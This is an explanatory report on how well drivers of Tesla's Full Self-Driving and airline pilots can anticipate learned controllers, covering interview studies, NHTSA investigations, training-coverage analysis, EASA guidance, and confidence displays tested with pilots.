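Far more people have supervised learned controllers on the road than in flight, where trials have involved a few pilots for a few flights each. Tesla owners use the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system for months or years at a time, and covered nearly 2 billion miles with it in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page presenting evidence for the system's approval in Europe. Researchers have interviewed some of these drivers at length. The interviews record what drivers believe they can anticipate, but not how often they are right.

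### From written rules to one network

Until 2024, FSD relied largely on hand-written code to decide how to drive in cities. Version 12 replaced that code with a neural network that turns camera images into steering, acceleration and braking. Sanchez's *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta* puts the replaced code at more than 300,000 lines. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car has no line of code for stopping at stop signs. The network learned from videos of human driving. FSD remains a Level 2 system in the industry's classification, so the driver still has to watch the road, be ready to take over at any moment and accept responsibility for what the car does.

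*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes two stages in training neural-network driving systems. The first copies good human drivers, which makes the car feel natural to supervise. The second uses reinforcement learning to do better than people in rare and dangerous situations. A driver who asks "What would I do?" should therefore predict the car fairly well in ordinary traffic, but less well in those situations, where developers have deliberately trained it to depart from human habits.

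Drivers also get some warning of what the car will do. A screen shows the planned path, and before a merge the steering wheel starts to turn and the car creeps forward. If these cues come early enough, drivers may not need to predict the car's next move.

### Interviews from before the change

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. All had Autopilot, an older Tesla system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. About four-fifths also had FSD Beta, a test version that still used hand-written planning at the time. On average, respondents had used Autopilot for 27 months and FSD Beta for eight.

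Drivers supervised Autopilot and FSD Beta differently. Forty-six people described taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot, and none described doing so with FSD Beta. One driver had taken over from FSD Beta 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Tesla had warned users by email that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but did not specify which failures to expect.

Drivers learned that road by road. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, used the same interviews to study why people switch the systems off. One driver kept FSD Beta on "a very short leash" in unfamiliar places because the driver had not tested it enough there. This kind of knowledge is more like a list of places than a rule, so it may not help much on a new road.

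Some surprises did almost nothing to help drivers predict the next one. One car braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear motorway, and its driver stopped using the system for a month. Another swerved hard enough to pull the driver's arm off the armrest. The driver later watched the recording and found no reason for the swerve.

In other cases the driver was the one who had lost track. One was listening to music on a long motorway drive when the car signalled and began to take an exit. The driver took over, thinking something had gone wrong, then saw on the map that it was the right exit.

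### When an intervention hides the answer

Many drivers took over because they expected the car to fail. One told Nordhoff, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Drivers therefore never learn whether some of their most important predictions were right.

Suppose a driver approaches a difficult left turn 100 times. On 20 approaches, the driver expects the car to fail and takes over. On the other 80, the driver trusts the car, and it turns safely 76 times. The driver was right those 76 times, but the 20 takeovers could all have been necessary or all unnecessary, so the driver's predictions could be anywhere from 76 to 96 per cent accurate. A driver who takes over more often learns even less, and may believe that every takeover prevented a crash.

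Engineers could narrow this range by replaying the recorded approaches in simulation and letting the software continue. The replay would need realistic traffic, because other drivers might have reacted to the car's next move.

### Interviews after version 12

Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024 for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Fifteen used the system for at least 90 per cent of their driving. At least 16 had started before version 12, so their answers probably draw on experience of both the earlier design and the version 12 design.

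Several drivers said they had learned the car's habits. One said they knew "what it's going to do most of the time", but described intersections where the car had behaved the same way 98 times and then, "out of the blue", did something different. A driver who always predicted the usual behaviour there would be right about 98 per cent of the time but would miss the exceptions, which are the cases that matter.

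These drivers had little formal instruction. One pointed out that FSD comes with no instruction booklet, and several had learned from YouTube, online posts or a spouse. This helped them learn about problems such as sudden braking and hesitant merging before they encountered them. The advice could also be outdated, since a video may show a software version that the viewer's car no longer runs.

Drivers also chose where to use the system. One switched it on only along a stretch of road "that I know it's good at", and others avoided busy city streets. This is sensible, but it makes the car seem more predictable than it would on roads chosen at random.

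The samples have a similar bias. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent of their respondents were men. Tesla had given early access to FSD Beta partly on the basis of safe driving scores. Mukherjee and colleagues found six of their 17 drivers on social media and the rest through direct outreach and referrals. They accepted only active users with at least six months' experience, which excluded anyone who gave up because they found the car too unpredictable. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* used a broader, weighted sample and found growing trust in Level 2 systems, but trust doesn't show whether drivers can predict what those systems will do.

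*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Mental Models of Autopilot?* comes closer to testing whether drivers can anticipate the system, because it examined their understanding of how Autopilot reacts in particular situations. But predicting how a lane-keeping system will behave on a motorway is much easier than predicting what an end-to-end network will do at a city intersection.

Tesla's own evidence includes one possible sign that drivers anticipate the system. When its engineering cars changed lanes in Europe, more than 90 per cent of drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed the line. They may have foreseen the lane change, but they may also have noticed the indicator or been making a routine check. A better test would compare these glances with those made when no lane change followed.

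### Updates and failures too rare to learn

A driver in the 2024 interviews said that their trust had to "restart" after each software update while they relearned what the car could and couldn't do. One of Nordhoff's respondents tried every update on the same stretches of road and stopped using the system if it did something very bad a few times. This is a reasonable test for familiar problems, but it can easily miss a new problem elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues stopped recruiting partly because updates meant that later participants might have been describing different software.

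Many updates are improvements, and one driver said that sudden braking had become less frequent. But a rarer failure is harder to learn, especially if the software changes before the driver meets it. Suppose someone drives 2,000 miles between updates, and a certain kind of failure occurs at random:

| Average distance between failures (miles) | Chance of meeting at least one before the next update |
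|---|---|
| 50 | almost 100% |
| 500 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 4% |

If failures occur every 500 miles and an alert driver catches 99 per cent of them, the driver misses one every 50,000 miles. If better software makes failures 100 times rarer, but the driver now catches only half, the driver misses one every 100,000 miles. The hundredfold improvement in the software has only halved the rate of missed failures.

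Serious crashes are too rare for a driver to learn from personally. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on roads other than motorways. Someone who drove 10,000 such miles a year would have one every 510 years on average. They warn that the figure doesn't adjust for who uses the system, or where. It also leaves out failures that drivers caught in time, so dangerous mistakes must be more common than major collisions.

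A failure too rare for a single driver to see can still occur many times across the whole fleet. One that occurs once every 5 million miles would happen about 400 times in 2 billion miles. Some failures recur in one place. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of several FSD cars running a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A local driver could have learned to expect this failure, but that knowledge may now be out of date.

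### What investigators found about expectations

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Investigators based this finding on 467 crashes, tests of the cars and comparisons with other manufacturers' systems.

The crash data are better evidence of whether drivers were paying attention than of how well they predicted what the car would do. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could tell how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Some may have expected the car to brake, and others may not have been looking.

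Another 111 crashes look more like mode confusion. The drivers apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while cruise control maintained the car's speed. Replacing the planning code with a neural network doesn't remove this problem, because the driver still has to know whether the system is steering.

The FSD investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 is more directly relevant to anticipation. It began with 58 reported incidents, mostly involving red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. In some, the car seems to have stopped at a red light and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this. Some drivers also complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

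NHTSA set out to examine whether unexpected manoeuvres by Tesla's driving system "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that they leave the driver no real chance to step in. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it would assess whether drivers get adequate indications of how the system is going to respond. NHTSA reaches no conclusion in these documents, and many of the incidents are allegations by drivers.

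In a separate investigation of FSD in glare and other poor visibility, NHTSA reviewed crashes in which the system had failed to detect the poor visibility or had warned the driver only just before impact. A driver who can see the road clearly sometimes has no way of knowing that the cameras' view is impaired.

An unexpected action can upset a driver's expectations without causing a crash. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended that investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. The agency added that closing the investigation didn't rule out a defect. Complaints described cars slowing suddenly with nothing ahead in the lane. A similar incident led one of Nordhoff's respondents to stop using the system for a month.

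### What carries over to flight crews

The problem of hidden outcomes also applies to pilots. A crew that disconnects a learned controller because they expect an error won't find out whether the error would have happened. Airlines could replay these cases in a simulator and show crews the result, including cases where the controller would not have made the error.

Pilots would also have trouble learning about rare failures from their own flights, but an airline can collect reports from all its crews and have them rehearse the failures in training. Laboratory results on exposure also suggest that people can learn more from a few chosen cases than from routine watching. Such training can cover only failures that someone has already found, and crews would need new examples whenever an update changed the controller.

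The drivers' lack of instruction is less relevant to airline pilots, who have to qualify on an aircraft before they fly it and continue training afterwards. Pilots also don't choose a controller out of enthusiasm, so they may be less forgiving than Tesla's early users. Certified avionics usually change more slowly than Tesla's software. For example, TCAS II version 7.1 took nearly six years of work. Crews would have longer to learn each version, but might also be less practised at noticing that an update had made their expectations wrong.

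A pilot at cruising altitude may have minutes to work out why a controller has begun an odd turn, while a driver has seconds. Near the ground or close to another aircraft, though, the pilot has little more time than the driver. A second pilot can help spot the problem, but if both learned what to expect from the controller on the same routine flights, they may make the same mistake.

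## Telling operators where a controller was trained to work

Tesla's drivers had to find out for themselves where Full Self-Driving worked well. An aircraft manufacturer could spare crews some of that effort by telling them where a controller was trained to work. Crews might then know when to doubt their own predictions, though they still wouldn't know what the controller would do. In situations that training didn't include, a network's output depends on how its weights happen to extend what it has learned, and nobody may ever have seen the result.

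### Approved conditions and training coverage

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as altitudes up to 40,000 feet and crosswinds up to 30 knots. Training coverage describes which situations the training data contained and how many examples there were of each. A system can have a wide ODD even if its training data contained few or no examples of some conditions within it.

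EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, 2024) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system operates and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of its machine-learning component. The ODD is more detailed. With a camera, for example, it might include image brightness and blur from vibration. Its ranges can also be narrower, so a pilot who knows the system's limits may not know those of the network inside it.

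Even a correct list of ranges can mislead, because it doesn't show which combinations of values occurred in training. Suppose designers train the three-unit altitude network on two kinds of flight: ordinary level-offs, and climbs at up to 3,000 feet per minute with at least 800 feet to go. The list would read "up to 1,000 feet to go, climb rates up to 3,000 feet per minute". A pilot who engages the controller at 3,000 feet per minute with 200 feet to go is within both ranges, but the training included nothing like this combination.

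The brake, the part of the network that slows a fast approach, never acts in either kind of training flight, so a network without it would do equally well in training. In the pilot's situation, the network with the brake commands a descent at 300 feet per minute, and the one without it commands a climb at 800. Neither the list of ranges nor the training data shows which network the pilot has.

### A million cells

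The problem grows quickly with the number of variables. If six variables have ten bins each, there are a million possible combinations. A training set of 200,000 samples can fill at most a fifth of them, even if it covers every variable's full range. Ten samples are enough to cover the ranges if the first has every variable in its lowest bin, the second has every variable in its second-lowest, and so on.

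The table shows what happens if the 200,000 samples are spread evenly at random, which is better than real data would manage.

| Variables considered together | Cells | Average samples per cell | Share of cells empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 20 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

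A manufacturer could truthfully say that the data included every combination of any four variables, even if more than four-fifths of the full combinations were missing. Random sampling would take about 4.6 million samples to cover 99 per cent of the million full combinations.

Recorded flight data fill far fewer cells than this, because one moment is much like the next. At one sample per second, 200,000 samples come from only about 56 hours of flying. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined data from simulated encounters for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that issues vertical advisories. They sorted 1.97 million rows by altitude difference, the aircraft's own vertical speed and the time to closest approach. The data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.4 per cent, with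 an average of about 305 rows in each filled cell. The data came from earlier test scenarios, not from training, and nobody had designed those scenarios to cover every cell.

Not all empty cells are dangerous. Some represent combinations that can't occur, and a network whose output changes smoothly will probably behave sensibly in an empty cell next to one that contains data. With evenly spread samples, only about 7 per cent of cells away from the edges would be empty along with all 12 adjoining cells, but clustered data leave much larger gaps.

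Stefani and colleagues also removed combinations they judged irrelevant to safety, in which the aircraft were too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left or were already separating vertically. The data filled 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.6 per cent. Removing those combinations is a sensible way to direct safety testing, but they still matter for anticipation, because a pilot would be surprised by a "climb" when the aircraft were already moving apart.

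The analysis also put all nine possible previous advisories into one bin. The system's next advisory can depend on the current one, so a cell may count as covered even if no test paired it with the pilot's current advisory. Stefani and colleagues point out that a single scenario is enough to count a cell as covered, and that coverage doesn't show the system behaved correctly there.

### What regulators ask for

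EASA's concept paper partly remedies misleading lists of variable ranges by letting designers make the range of one variable depend on the value of another. For the altitude network, the operational design domain could allow a vertical speed of 3,000 feet per minute only with at least 800 feet to go. EASA also suggests dividing the possible inputs into cells and counting the data points in each.

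Pilots have little need to know about coverage if designers fill every relevant cell before approval, because coverage then matches the ODD. But EASA leaves cell size to be decided case by case and expects the assessment to require a lot of expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly finds that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into an ODD and a network. A designer could therefore choose cells so large that gaps in coverage don't show up in the count.

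For use in flight, EASA asks designers to do the following:

- monitor whether the inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution;
- provide an indication of confidence in the output;
- include procedures for handling the results of this monitoring in users' training and instructions;
- tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act.

EASA's list of things an explanation might contain includes an overview of "the assumptions and context used for training of the AI-based system". This is the closest EASA comes to asking for a description of what the training covered, but it is an example rather than a requirement. EASA also says users need explanations partly so that they can anticipate the AI's behaviour, but none of these objectives requires a test of whether pilots can do so.

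Issue 2 does not cover reinforcement learning or controllers that keep learning in service. In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described Issue 3 as proposed.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has also begun to write rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists Article 13 among the relevant parts of the Act. That article requires instructions for use that describe a system's limitations and, where appropriate, give relevant information about its training data. If the final aviation rules keep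 this requirement, they could give pilots some information about what the training covered, though a list of ranges might be enough to comply. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a regulation. A passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace makes the developer of a learned system responsible for considering the range of operating conditions over the product's whole life. If conditions later fall outside that range, the FAA would handle the change through the same safety programme it uses for conventional systems. The passage doesn't cover combinations of conditions or what to tell pilots.

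The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*). That month, the joint committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee's work on pilots and reinforcement learning is due later. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists target dates of December 2026 for a report on human factors and June 2027 for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

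### Distance from the training data

An aircraft can also check its coverage in flight and warn the pilot. The most direct method measures how far the current situation *x* is from the nearest training example *xᵢ*:

*d*(*x*) = minᵢ √( Σⱼ ((*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢⱼ) / *s*ⱼ)² )

Here *j* runs over the inputs, and *s*ⱼ is the size of input *j*'s range, so that feet and feet per minute count equally. A warning appears when *d* exceeds a threshold, which designers might set so that 99 per cent of ordinary flights stay below it.

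The method works well for the altitude network, whose inputs have ranges of 1,000 feet and 3,000 feet per minute. With 200 feet to go, the distance to the nearest training example is about 0.45 at 3,000 feet per minute and about 0.02 at 900 feet per minute, which is a slightly unusual level-off. Both cases would pass if each input were checked only against its own range.

The usual failure comes from inputs that hardly affect the controller. Suppose the network also receives 30 such inputs, including outside temperature and fuel weight, and each differs by 0.2 from the nearest training example. The distances become about 1.18 for the fast approach and 1.10 for the ordinary level-off. A threshold that catches the fast approach will produce many false warnings, because harmless differences now account for most of the distance. EASA therefore considers monitoring fairly simple with few inputs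 but much harder with camera images.

The threshold is also hard to choose. Stefani and colleagues describe a related measure that counts everything inside a sphere around each data point as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius, and coverage can exceed 100 per cent if the spheres overlap.

### Disagreement among networks

Designers can also train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights. In well-covered situations, the data force the networks to agree. Where there are no data, their outputs may differ. With *K* networks, the disagreement is the standard deviation of their commands:

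*u*(*x*) = √( (1/*K*) Σₖ (πₖ(*x*) − π̄(*x*))² )

where πₖ(*x*) is the command from network *k* and π̄(*x*) is the average command.

Suppose five altitude networks command 800, 805, 795, 800 and 800 feet per minute in an ordinary level-off. Their disagreement, measured by the standard deviation, is about 3 feet per minute. In the fast approach, only some of them happen to have learned to brake, and they command 800, 800, 700, 500 and −300. The disagreement rises to about 415, which should clearly trigger a warning.

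But if none of the five had developed a brake, all might command 800, and the disagreement would be zero in a situation the pilot needs to know about. Networks with the same structure and training data can easily share a mistake. The collision-avoidance controller described earlier always turned right because its training contained no traffic from the right, and five versions of it would probably all have done the same.

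Disagreement between networks can also be high in situations that training covered well. If "climb" and "descend" are almost equally good, small differences between the networks will lead them to choose differently. A pilot may then see a warning even though either choice would be safe.

### Forecasts of the system's own success

A system can simulate what will happen if it follows its policy, rather than compare the situation with past data. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used this method for a robot crossing a grid. The robot gained 100 points for reaching its goal, and lost 100 for falling into a crater and 1 for each move. Before each task, a program ran 100 simulations, compared the gains above a chosen threshold with the losses below it, and gave the result one of five labels from "very bad"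 to "very good".

With their threshold of zero, the formula printed in the paper can't produce a negative score, although the two worst labels require one. A simpler formula for the same purpose is:

score = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

*G* is the average amount by which a run beats the threshold, counting losing runs as zero. *L* is the average amount by which a run falls short, counting winning runs as zero. If 80 of the 100 runs score 70 points and 20 score −110, *G* is 56 and *L* is 22. The score is 0.44, which is "good" on the paper's scale. If only half the runs succeed, the score is −0.22, or "fair".

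Such a forecast is only as accurate as the simulation. If simulated aircraft never turn late, a collision-avoidance system could forecast success in 99 encounters out of 100 and be badly wrong about real traffic. The forecast then misses the same situations that training missed. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, some robots moved at random half of the time, but the simulations appear to have used the robot's normal policy, so those robots' forecasts would have been too optimistic.

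A second program can help to correct such forecasts. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained one to judge when a robot's assessment of itself is reliable. In a simulated navigation task and a handling task with a robot arm, it separated likely successes from likely failures much better than the original assessment did, even when the original separated them poorly. But it also learns from examples, so it may have the same trouble in conditions it hasn't seen.

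All three signals can warn a pilot without showing what the controller will do. The same is true of the display of a damaged aircraft's safe limits in the adaptive-control experiments.

### Experiments with pilots in icing

Research on icing aids shows why pilots need a warning when a system is likely to be wrong. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had one that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both aids helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if the aid gave commands.

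McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether information about a decision aid's confidence helps pilots. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. According to Taylor, the display showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

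Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An overall reliability figure has the same weakness as a list of ranges, because it applies one statement to very different situations. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time in common icing, which makes up 80 per cent of encounters, and 20 per cent of the time in rare icing, which makes up the rest. Its overall reliability is 80 per cent. A pilot who knows only that figure will trust the aid slightly too little in common icing and far too much in rare icing.

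This is the best evidence that a signal about competence can improve pilots' expectations, because it comes from experienced pilots using a neural-network aid. But McGuirl and Sarter measured the pilots' estimates of how often the aid was right, not their predictions of what it would advise next. A confidence display also combines every possible source of error, so pilots can't tell from it whether low confidence comes from a gap in training or a noisy sensor.

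### Robots that report their competence

In the robot experiment, 155 people recruited online could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. They saw a label before only some of the tasks. For some participants the label came from the simulations, and for others it was random.

Participants failed significantly less often with reports based on the simulations than without reports. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and put its strength at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic implies about 0.15, which is small. They also treated 904 tasks as independent although each person completed several, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result.

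People also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report. Calling off a hopeless task is a good use of the information, but it means the fall in failures doesn't necessarily reflect better driving. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. In a companion paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, the same researchers report that self-assessments led to better-informed choices between manual and automatic control, and to more trust.

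The choice of who controls the robot is more relevant to anticipation than trust is. Conlon and colleagues measured this choice as the robot's moves minus the participant's moves, divided by the total. If the robot makes 24 of 30 moves, the score is 0.6. A participant who has learned when the robot will struggle should score low on hard tasks and high on easy ones. The measure shows whether people expect the robot to fail, but not whether they could predict its next move.

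Taylor's dogfight display estimated the chance of winning with a separate program, based on the agent's results in similar situations. The estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it has to be reliable to be useful and should probably combine an outside assessment with the agent's own. Estimating from similar situations has a coverage problem too, because an unusual fight has few similar ones to compare it with.

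Some pilots in that evaluation wanted the display to indicate attack or defence only when they were on the defensive. Taylor connects this with a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada, in which any of four kinds of cue helped people adjust their trust. Okamura and Yamada advise showing a cue only when trust needs correcting. For example, a pilot who could succeed at a task 80 per cent of the time might think an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it really succeeds 70 per cent. A warning is useful here because the pilot is leaving the task to the less capable of the two. But the system needs all three success rates to apply this rule.

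### Testing a description of coverage

These experiments tested confidence levels, forecasts of success or cues about trust, which change from one situation to the next. None of them gave pilots a description of the conditions the controller was trained for. Pilots would learn such a description in their own training, and would then have to remember it and recognise when it applies.

Pilots can't memorise a map of a million cells, so a few sentences about important gaps in the training might be more useful, such as "training included fast climbs only with at least 800 feet to go". EUROCONTROL's recommended training notes for ACAS Xa already describe exceptions in this way, although the exceptions are in the system's behaviour, not its training. Whether a few sentences are enough depends on how many gaps there are and whether pilots would recognise them from the cockpit.

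A suitable experiment would show three groups of pilots the same recordings of a learned controller. The first group would receive only the recordings, the second would also receive a list of the ranges covered in training, and the third would receive the recordings, the list and a short description of the combinations missing from the training data. All the pilots would then predict the controller's commands in new situations, giving an interval they were 90 per cent sure would contain each command. Half of the situations would resemble the training data, and half would be within every listed range but absent from the data.

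A good description should lead pilots to give wider ranges in situations absent from the controller's training and leave their other answers unchanged. If pilots with only the list were as sure in those situations as in the familiar ones, but wrong more often, the list would have misled them.
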